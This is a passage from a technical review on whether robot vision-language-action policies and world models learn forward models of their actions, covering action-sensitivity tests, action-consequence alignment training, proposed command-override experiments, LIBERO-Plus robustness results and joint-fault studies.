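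Gaggar and colleagues report that noise improved sensitivity to the action by about 16% on the pushing task and 48% on the peg task, but the scores in the table give about 14% and 46%. The reported figures match their results for larger changes to the action. On the peg task, the model trained on clean demonstrations would have done better by ignoring the change.

The peg task also shows most clearly that position error and AP measure different things. In predictions one step ahead, the models trained on clean and noisy demonstrations had the same position error, 0.025, but AP scores of 0.89 and 0.65, respectively.

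The variance formula suggests that noise helps because it makes the demonstrator's actions harder to predict from the observation, so ignoring those actions increases a model's training error more. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree were added to the camera's turns, ignoring the action would cause a typical error of about 10 pixels instead of 2.2.

Uniform coverage did worst, with the highest AP after five steps on both tasks, although by this reasoning it should have done well too. Gaggar and colleagues think 100,000 interactions were too few when spread so thinly. The test also started from states that a trained agent reaches, and noisy demonstrations stay fairly close to those. So it seems to matter that the actions vary in the situations the robot will meet.

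Noise didn't help in every case. On the pushing task, the noisy model scored 1.31 when predicting one step ahead, while the clean model scored 0.76. The noisy model scored above 1 on both tasks when predicting ten steps ahead. A model's forward model can therefore be useful over one period and misleading over another, so evaluators should report how far ahead they tested.

The main practical limitation is that the measure requires carrying out two actions from exactly the same state, which for now is possible only in simulation. It also covers only the second of the four questions, so a model could score 0 and still have no influence on what the robot perceives or does.

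### From self-tickling to wrong actions that fit better

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of world models on neuroscience experiments about self-tickling. In those experiments, reported in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), people moved a robot arm with their left hand while a second robot touched their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch when a robot produced it on its own.

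The researchers then varied the delay and angle between the left hand's movement and the touch on the right hand. The touch felt more tickly as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds, and as its direction rotated by up to 90 degrees from that of the movement. These results are summarised in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999). The left hand made the same movement throughout, and the right hand felt the same touch. Only the match between them changed, so a general loss of sensitivity during movement can't easily explain the result. The researchers propose that the touch feels more tickly the further it departs from the forward model's prediction.

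Wang and colleagues disturb the same match inside a world model. They keep the present state and the recorded future fixed and give the model a different action from the one that connected them. Let z and z' be the model's codes for the present and future images, and P its predictor. The error for an action a is

E(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z'‖².

By analogy with tickling, giving a model the wrong action should raise its prediction error. Researchers looked for exceptions in two small world models, LeWM and SMWM, by moving each recorded action a short distance in the direction that most reduced the error. They used 10,000 transitions from each of four simulated environments, whose tasks were navigating between rooms, moving a two-jointed arm, pushing a block and moving a cube. Many of the altered actions gave a lower error than the true ones. When the researchers ran samples of these actions in the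 simulator, the outcomes differed on average from the recorded ones.

This matters for planning, because a planner that treats the recorded future as its goal would choose the wrong action. But it is weaker evidence about whether the model has learned the effects of actions. In the camera example, a model that predicts a shift of −9 pixels per degree is nearly right. For a 3-degree turn, it predicts −27 pixels when the true shift is −30. Its prediction for a 3.3-degree turn, about −30, fits that true shift better, although a 3.3-degree turn would actually move the wall by −33. The table compares this model with three others.

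| Predicted shift of the wall | Error on the recorded 3° turn | AP for one more degree | Does a nearby wrong turn fit better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 pixels per degree (correct) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always −30 pixels | 0 | 1 | No |
| −10 pixels per degree, plus a constant error of 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes, 3.5° |
| −9 pixels per degree | 3 | 0.1 | Yes, 3.3° |

The passive predictor in the second row gives every action the same error, so no wrong action fits better than the true one, and the predictor has no recorded error. The two models below it fail the test, although they represent the effect of turning much better. AP is more useful for AE-2.

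Even with a perfect forward model, a wrong action can have a lower prediction error than the true one on a single transition. If vibration makes the wall shift by −32 pixels during a 3-degree turn, a turn of 3.2 degrees will fit better. Wang and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, the true action has the lowest error on average, and that another action can tie with it only if both lead to the same expected outcome. They accept that small prediction errors may explain some of the exceptions, but exceptions remained when they changed the actions by five times as much.

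### Training the model to prefer the true action

Their remedy, action-consequence alignment (ACA), adds a training loss to the usual prediction loss. For each recorded action a, the program finds a nearby alternative â with a lower predicted error, as in the test, and computes

L = max(0, average of [E(a) − E(â)]),

where the average runs over a batch of examples. The loss is positive when the alternatives fit the recorded futures better than the true actions do. In the camera example, the model with −9 pixels per degree gets an error of 9 for the true 3-degree turn and 1.44 for an alternative of 3.2 degrees. The loss is 7.56, and reducing it pushes the model towards −10 pixels per degree. The passive predictor's loss is 0, so ACA would leave it as it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ACA alone doesn't rule out a model that ignores its action. They rely on the other training losses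 to prevent this.

Planning improved in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on a strict version of the navigation task, where SMWM's success rate rose from 82.0% to 95.8%. On a strict version of the cube task, it rose from 66.2% to 72.4%. The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers repeated only the planner's random search, not the training, and tuned ACA's settings separately for each task.

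Results with less training data give better evidence that the choice of alternative actions matters. With 5% of the data, SMWM succeeded 24.0% of the time on the strict cube task. Comparing true actions with randomly altered ones raised this to 25.6%, and comparing them with the alternatives that the model wrongly favoured raised it to 36.4%.

The researchers also ran the favoured alternatives in the simulator and added the actual outcomes to the training data. This improved planning more than adding the outcomes of equally large random changes from the same states. Like Gaggar and colleagues' noise, the added data give the model examples of what happens when the robot departs from its usual behaviour, but they concentrate on departures whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

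### An override test for a policy without a predictor

Both tests require a predictor that takes an action as input. An ordinary VLA outputs the action, so substituting another action afterwards can't change the activations that led to it. The OpenVLA probing experiments did not address this problem because they never changed the action. A comparable test for a VLA would have to override the command before it reaches the motors and look for a response when the next observation arrives.

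A researcher could run the test in a simulator by sampling the policy from one saved state, with different random noise each time, until it has produced two commands of equal size in opposite directions, such as 3 centimetres left and 3 centimetres right. The researcher would then run all four combinations of commanded and executed movements and record the policy's activations at the next observation.

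| Policy commands | Robot moves | Next image |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Hand on the left |
| Left | Right | Hand on the right |
| Right | Left | Hand on the left |
| Right | Right | Hand on the right |

Let s(c,e) be the strength of some activation when the policy commands c and the robot executes e. The mismatch score is

M = s(left,right) + s(right,left) − s(left,left) − s(right,right).

The score M cancels separate responses to the image and to the command. For example, if an activation rises by 2 when the hand is on the right and by 1 when the policy has commanded left, the four values are 3, 0, 1 and 2, and M is 0. If it instead rises by 5 only when command and movement disagree, M is 10.

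Taking both commands from the same state is important because a policy that remembers earlier images could otherwise react to a movement just because demonstrators rarely make it. That reaction would reflect a passive predictor's error. When both commands come from the same state, the policy could have issued either one, so only a record of what it commanded can distinguish the matching runs from the mismatched ones.

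The commands should also be the same size, because research on mice suggests that movement itself may amplify visual responses. In the experiments that *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* reviews, a mouse runs through a virtual corridor that freezes for a second while the mouse keeps running. Some neurons in the visual cortex then respond strongly, as if signalling that the expected motion is missing. *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* offers another explanation, based on the finding that many of these neurons also respond to interruptions in moving patterns that the mouse is only watching. They may respond best to slow or stationary images, with running amplifying the response. Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, defend this view against critics and want a new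 definition of mismatch neurons. Comparing movement with rest in a robot could likewise make amplification look like a prediction signal, but two movements of equal size should amplify responses about equally.

A positive M would show that the policy compares its command with what happened. But it might do so with an inverse model, by inferring the movement from the images afterwards, without predicting them beforehand.

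Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, tested whether people feel their own touch as weaker because they predict it. Participants tapped a sensor with their right index finger, and a motor immediately tapped the left index finger below it. The tap on the left finger felt about 71% as strong as it was. On occasional trials, the researchers secretly moved the sensor away, so the right finger hit nothing, but the motor still delivered the tap on time. That tap felt about as weak, at 73%, whereas a tap delayed by half a second felt 95% as strong. Participants who never made contact with the sensor didn't show this weakening. The effect therefore depended on expecting contact, not on judging afterwards whether it had occurred.

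For a robot, the equivalent test would execute the command exactly but change its effect on an object. For example, the gripper could close around a cup and rise while the simulator leaves the cup on the table. An inverse model that infers only the arm's movement would detect no error. A policy that predicted the cup would rise should respond to the image of the cup still on the table, and it should respond less to the same image if it had commanded the gripper to rise without closing.

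### Forcing part of an action chunk

The override test can't detect a prediction that π0 computes while generating a chunk and then discards. Testing for one requires intervening in the action expert. A program could hold the first ten commands at chosen values during all ten flow-matching steps, much as real-time chunking does with commands the robot is about to carry out, and let the network generate the other forty.

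Forcing the robot's hand 4 centimetres to the left and checking whether later commands bring it back would be a weak test for a forward model. If the commands are target positions, later commands can specify the cup's position without any correction for the shift. If they are changes in position, the network could compensate by adding up its own commands, as VLASH does, which would show at most a very simple forward model of the arm.

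In a harder version of the test, the researcher would force a movement that nudges the cup 5 centimetres to the left before the gripper closes. The network receives no image of the cup in its new place, so its remaining commands can aim there only if it has predicted the nudge's effect or learned to follow that movement with commands aimed further left. As a control, the researcher would force a similar movement that passes just above the cup. If the network predicts the nudge's effect, its later commands should shift only when the movement hits the cup. Using nudges that don't appear in the demonstrations would make a learned habit a less likely explanation for the shift.

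A probe could then show whether activations in the action expert encode the cup's new position, and altering that encoding should change where the gripper closes. If all of this worked, that would be strong evidence that π0 uses a forward model in control. If the later commands didn't shift, that would be weaker evidence against a forward model, since such an unusual chunk might disrupt the network for other reasons.

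### What the results would mean, and which policies could pass

The most convincing result in the override test would be a mismatch signal with three further properties. It should grow with the difference between the commanded and executed movements. It should disappear if the researcher also replaces the policy's record of its command with the one the robot carried out. And it should affect the robot's next action, which the researcher can check by applying the formula for M to the next command. Together with a response to the cup that stays on the table, this would meet the strict reading of AE-2 and show the surprise at violated contingencies that Chandaria and colleagues want to see.

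The overrides should be rare if the policy can learn or adapt from its memory. People adapt quite quickly when the effects of their actions change. In the tickling experiment in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants who had experienced a 150-millisecond delay became less likely to rate a delayed touch as more ticklish than an immediate one. If a robot's mismatch signal also faded after many identical overrides, that would be further evidence of a learned forward model.

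If a policy had a record of its commands and M stayed near zero in every layer and in the next command, that would be evidence against a forward model. The researcher would also need to show that the same procedure detects a signal in a system that should have one, such as DayDreamer. If the policy has no record of its commands, M is guaranteed to be zero whatever the network computes before it acts.

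| System | Keeps earlier images or states? | Keeps its earlier commands? | Could it pass the override test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, OpenVLA, GR-3 | No | No | No |
| GR-1, GR-2, DreamZero, π0.6 with MEM | Yes | No | No |
| Sendai and colleagues' correction network | Yes, as features | Yes, the planned chunk | Yes |
| PredVLA | Yes, in its internal state | Yes, but it can revise them | Yes, though the signal might fade |
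| DayDreamer | Yes, in its internal state | Yes | Yes |

The test would be possible if the policies in the first two rows received their last command as an input. But M would still be zero for a policy that had only learned to repeat that command, because the policy would repeat it whether or not the robot had carried it out.

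## Recovery from disturbances as evidence

Disturbing a robot and watching what it does is much easier than running the override test, which requires a simulator and access to the policy's activations. When a robot picks up a cup it dropped, or continues its task after someone pushes its arm, it may be correcting a mismatch between what it expected and what it detected, but a policy can also recover without expecting anything.

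### Looking again

A thermostat turns the heating on when an open window cools the room. It does this by comparing the present temperature with a setting, without having predicted that the room would stay warm. A robot policy may recover from dropping a cup in much the same way. The next image shows a cup on the table and an empty gripper, much like the image at the start of the task, so the policy reaches for the cup again.

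A policy like this can have a high success rate. Suppose it grasps the cup in 70% of attempts and keeps no record of its failures. If it gets three attempts, each with the same chance of success, it will pick up the cup 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time.

Demonstrations that include corrections make recovery even easier. When an operator drops a cup and picks it up again, the recording pairs an image of the dropped cup with the movement that retrieves it, and behaviour cloning treats this pair like any other. π0's training data included such recoveries by design. A robot trained on them may regrasp a cup simply because people did so when the image looked similar.

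Without such examples, recovery often fails. Park and colleagues tested Fast-WAM and a similar model, ImageWAM, on a simulated task in which a two-armed robot handles two bottles. Both models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects. They succeeded every time when the researchers left the target in place or moved it before the robot started. When the researchers moved it after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched anything, the success rate fell to 66.7% for Fast-WAM and 72.9% for ImageWAM.

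Taking new images more often helped Fast-WAM only a little when targets kept moving. With new images every 24 actions, it succeeded in 10.0% of 300 trials on one task and 33.3% of 192 trials on another. Taking them every 8 actions raised these rates to 13.0% and 38.5%. The new images showed where the target had gone, but the policy still relied on the trajectories in its demonstrations.

Success and failure in such trials therefore depend heavily on what the demonstrations covered. A robot with a good forward model of its arm could still fail to reach a moved bottle if it could not use the model to choose a new movement.

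### Moving the object, moving the robot and changing the relation

The panning camera shows why it matters what the experimenter disturbs. Let a be the commanded turn in degrees and s the resulting shift of the cup's image in pixels. Then

s = w − 10(ga + b),

where w is the shift caused by the cup's own movement, b is any extra turn caused by a push, and g is the motor gain, the fraction of the commanded turn that the motor carries out. Normally w and b are 0 and g is 1, so the forward model is s = −10a.

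If someone moves the object or the robot, a forward model's prediction can be wrong even though the model is still right about what the robot's commands do. A policy can recover without a prediction by taking a new image and continuing from the new arrangement, though it may need a prediction to detect that a push occurred.

Changing the gain affects every later command. At half the normal gain, a command to turn 3 degrees right shifts the image by −15 pixels instead of −30, an error of +15. A command to turn 2 degrees left shifts it by +10 instead of +20, an error of −10. These errors are proportional to the command, unlike errors from a moved cup or a push. A robot that detected this pattern could work out that its motor had weakened.

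Shifting the camera, adding a delay and disabling a joint also change the relation between command and sensation. Only disturbances of this type directly test whether a robot has a model of that relation. Even then, tolerating the change is weak evidence, as the cup-tracking robot with the new lens showed. Each of its turns leaves a fraction 1 − g of the offset. If the cup starts 30 pixels from the centre, its offset after n turns is

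30(1 − g)ⁿ.

At half the normal gain, the offset is less than one pixel after five turns. The robot eventually centres the cup for any gain between 0 and 2. Reversing the motor is a harder test, because with a gain of −1 the offset doubles at every turn.

Adaptation followed by an after-effect would be stronger evidence. Suppose a robot with half the normal gain learns to command 6 degrees when the cup is 30 pixels off. If the gain then returns to normal without warning, the robot's next turn will be twice as large as needed, leaving the cup 30 pixels off on the other side. The simple tracker would command 3 degrees, as always, and centre the cup at once. The overshoot would show that the robot had stored a new relation between turning and seeing.

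An after-effect doesn't prove that a robot makes predictions, because the robot might have stored what it learned as an inverse model. But it does show that the robot registered a departure from the usual rules, as O'Regan and Noë require. π0 and OpenVLA can't produce an after-effect of this type, because their weights stay fixed while they run and they keep no record of earlier steps. DayDreamer's walking robot could produce one, because it was still learning when the researchers pushed it.

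### Camera shifts and starting poses in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the camera position, the arm's starting pose, object layout, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, and scores differ greatly between these seven factors, which averages such as Simple-WAM's 79.5% don't show.

The camera factor changes the relation between movement and image by moving the outside camera up to twice as far away, swinging it around the scene or tilting it by up to 10 degrees. The starting-pose factor changes the arm's initial joint angles.

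| Success rate (%) | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 |
| The same model after training on varied scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 |

On ordinary LIBERO, OpenVLA succeeded 76.5% of the time, and four other models all scored above 94%. Newer policies do better on the altered tasks, but changes to the camera and starting pose can still be weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 65.7% on camera changes and 60.8% on starting pose changes, compared with 94.9% for lighting and 94.1% for background. It cautions that the factors differ in difficulty, so the gaps alone don't establish a cause.

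The camera factor is a less direct test of a forward model than it seems, because it moves only the outside camera and leaves the wrist camera in its usual place on the robot's hand. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. A policy can therefore tolerate a moved outside camera partly by relying on the wrist camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view during training and testing for this reason.

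A policy can also learn about different camera positions from examples. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful recordings from more varied scenes, which raised its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. A single image is often a good indication of where the camera is, so the policy didn't have to compare what it saw after moving with what it had expected to see.

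The same training raised the starting-pose score by only 8.6 points. Fei and colleagues take poor performance on this factor as a sign of weak reasoning about the arm's geometry, but a policy could fail because it had no suitable movement to copy, even if it had learned what its commands do. A new starting pose puts the robot in positions that the demonstrations covered poorly and gives the wrist camera an unfamiliar initial view. It doesn't change what a command does to the hand, at least when the command specifies a movement of the hand.

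*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that changing the coordinates of the actions improved performance on both factors. Most policies specify movements along axes fixed to the robot's surroundings, so the numbers for reaching a cup depend on the direction of the reach. The new method uses local axes that depend on the current observation. It scored 69.7% on the camera factor and 66.0% on starting pose, the two factors where it improved most. A better description of the action can apparently improve performance without any forecast of its effects.

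### Four ways of adding prediction to one policy

In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether future prediction helps with these factors. They started with a policy that combines a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with an action network, then added prediction in four ways, using the same data and training schedule for each version. In the main comparison, every version learned to predict visual features of the images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead.

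In the alignment version, the vision-language model's representation of the current image has to support a prediction of future features, made by an auxiliary predictor that the robot doesn't use after training. The query version adds 16 learned vectors that collect information about the future, and the action network can read them. In the parallel-network version, a second network refines features of the current image into a prediction, and the action network reads its intermediate layers. The external predictor finishes its prediction before passing it to the action network.

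None of the four predictors takes the action as an input. Ma and colleagues say they study anticipating future images "under demonstration trajectories", which is passive prediction.

| Success rate (%) | Camera | Starting pose | All seven factors | Moving objects, simulated | Moving objects, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 48.2 | 51.4 | 71.8 | 10.6 | 28.8 |
| Alignment | 58.0 | 49.7 | 74.1 | 11.9 | 36.3 |
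| Queries | 54.4 | 50.6 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| Parallel network | 59.7 | 53.5 | 76.2 | 15.5 | 65.0 |
| External predictor | 55.7 | 46.8 | 74.7 | 15.1 | 56.3 |

Prediction raised the camera score by 6.2 to 11.5 points. Its effect on the starting-pose score ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.1.

The simulated tests with moving objects made 100 attempts at each of 35 tasks. The real-robot tests made 40 attempts at each task, using a Franka arm that had to pick up a moving tomato or place one on a plate. Every version with prediction did better than the original policy, and on the real robot the parallel network more than doubled the original's success rate. The two versions that keep a separate predictor at run time gained the most.

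Passive prediction should be useful in these tasks. A moving tomato's path does not depend on the robot's commands until the gripper touches it. A policy that can predict that path can aim ahead of the tomato without predicting the effects of its own actions.

### What the pattern implies about self-models

The first two columns don't establish that predicting the future teaches a policy about its surroundings but not about its own body. The predictors never received commands, so training did not specifically require them to learn what commands do. The study doesn't show whether including commands would have changed the starting-pose scores. The starting-pose factor is also a poor test of a self-model, because a robot with an accurate forward model of its arm could still score poorly if it had too few demonstrations to follow.

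Most of the changes on starting pose are small enough to be due to chance. *RoboSeed* counts 1,550 variants of this factor. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1550) ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 1.8 points if the results are independent. The external predictor's loss of 4.6 points is harder to dismiss, but the scores for individual factors come from one training run per version, and another run might have given a different result.

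The contrast between the two factors persists across other versions of the experiment. Ma and colleagues tried each design with six types of visual features, making 24 versions. Of these, 19 beat the original policy on the camera factor, but only 8 did on starting pose.

Some of the parallel network's gain on the camera factor did not depend on predicting the future. The network also gives the policy extra capacity and a second set of features from the current image. With these additions but no prediction objective, the policy scored 56.5% on the camera factor, which accounts for 8.3 of the 11.5 points gained. Its highest score on starting pose, 54.9%, came when the network was trained to match the current image's features instead of future ones. The external predictor gives better evidence that prediction helps. Without the prediction objective, the policy with this predictor scored 47.5%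 on the camera factor, slightly below the original policy, so its gain did depend on learning to predict.

The world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) shows the opposite pattern, scoring 96.2% on the starting-pose factor and 60.9% on the camera factor. Its training gives extra weight to errors along "action-responsive directions". Learning how actions change things might help a robot cope with unfamiliar poses. But the model outperformed systems that differ from it in many other ways, so the score alone doesn't show that the weighting was responsible.

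In the study by Ma and colleagues, all four versions became more tolerant of a moved camera, though none of their predictors could represent the effect of a particular command. The alignment version doesn't even run its predictor when it controls the robot. Tolerating a camera shift is therefore not good evidence that a policy has a model of the relation between movement and image, even though the shift changes that relation.

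### Robots with stiff and disabled joints

Few experiments seem to have changed a VLA-controlled robot's body so that the same command produces a different movement. Two projects from 2026 did this by disabling or weakening the robot's joints. Tests with added delay, such as those of real-time chunking, mainly measured whether the robot could still do its task, not whether it adapted to the delay.

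*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with one joint locked, restricted in range or slowed by friction. With a locked joint, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 95.8% to 42.3%. Success rates depended on which joint was locked, ranging from 0% to 86.9% for π0.5.

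A locked joint makes some tasks physically impossible, so the results with friction are more informative. Even at 300 times the normal friction, the arm could still reach the same positions, but π0.5 averaged only 55.1%. Like reduced gain, friction makes the joint move less than the command specifies. The simple cup-tracking robot would make up the difference by looking again and turning further. π0.5 also receives new images, but they were often not enough.

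Another experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests why. They locked a joint for some time, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot succeeded. This decline isn't evidence of after-effects, because a policy without memory can't have adapted to the lock. Only the positions of the arm and the objects carried over from the locked period, so the robot was in effect starting from an unfamiliar pose, much as it does in LIBERO-Plus or after a long push.

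Jo and colleagues also added a small network that uses recent commands and joint movements to correct the arm's commands. Part of it had learned from labelled examples to detect a fault and identify the affected joint. The rest learned to bring the arm back towards the path it would have followed with healthy joints. This raised π0.5's average with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2%. On a real arm with a locked joint, π0.5 alone failed every attempt to pick up and place a bowl, but it mostly succeeded with the corrections. However, learning to detect and correct for faults in this way didn't require the network to predict what a command would do.

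*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenVLA-OFT unchanged and adds a network that receives each joint's commands and movements over the last 16 steps. This network summarises what the arm can still do in a compact code, which another network uses to correct the commands. During training, the code is also used to predict how far each joint and the hand will move under a given command. This trains a forward model of the body, but not of what the cameras will show.

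The researchers trained the added networks with one joint locked at a time, using four of the arm's seven joints. They then locked a joint that had never been locked in training and tested the robot on 28 LIBERO tasks.

| | Success rate with the new joint locked (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 24.8 |
| With corrections but no record of past steps | 39.4 |
| With corrections but no prediction objective | 43.7 |
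| Complete system | 59.3 |

The success rate with healthy joints hardly changed, at 90.8% compared with 91.4% for OpenVLA-OFT alone. The prediction objective accounts for an average of 15.6 points of the gain with a locked joint over three training runs. This is fairly good evidence that learning what commands do can help a robot cope with a changed body, which none of the LIBERO-Plus results could show.

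The researchers also tested changes that the networks hadn't been trained on. When the joint locked partway through a task, corrections raised the success rate from 50.4% to 72.4%. The weights were fixed by then, so the system had to detect the change from its recent record or from the state of the arm. The test closest to altered gain reduced the joint to 75%, 50% or 25% of its normal effectiveness. Corrections raised the average success rate from 44.2% to 62.3%, although a simpler network that didn't process each joint separately did about as well, at 64.1%.

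It is less clear whether the complete system makes predictions at run time. The small networks that predict movements run only during training. What remains at run time seems closer to an estimate of each joint's g than a prediction of what the next command will do. But the code also takes in the VLA's current command, so it could contain an expected movement, which a probe could test for. As with π0 and its added predictor, any forward model here belongs to the combined system, not to OpenVLA-OFT alone.

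Khoshnazar and colleagues report no test of after-effects, but their system would suit one. If an experimenter freed the locked joint mid-movement, the system's record would still show a joint that doesn't respond. The robot should briefly continue to correct for the lock and so miss in the opposite direction. This error should fade within 16 steps, because the record covers only that many. If the corrections depended only on the arm's current state, they would stop as soon as the joint was freed.
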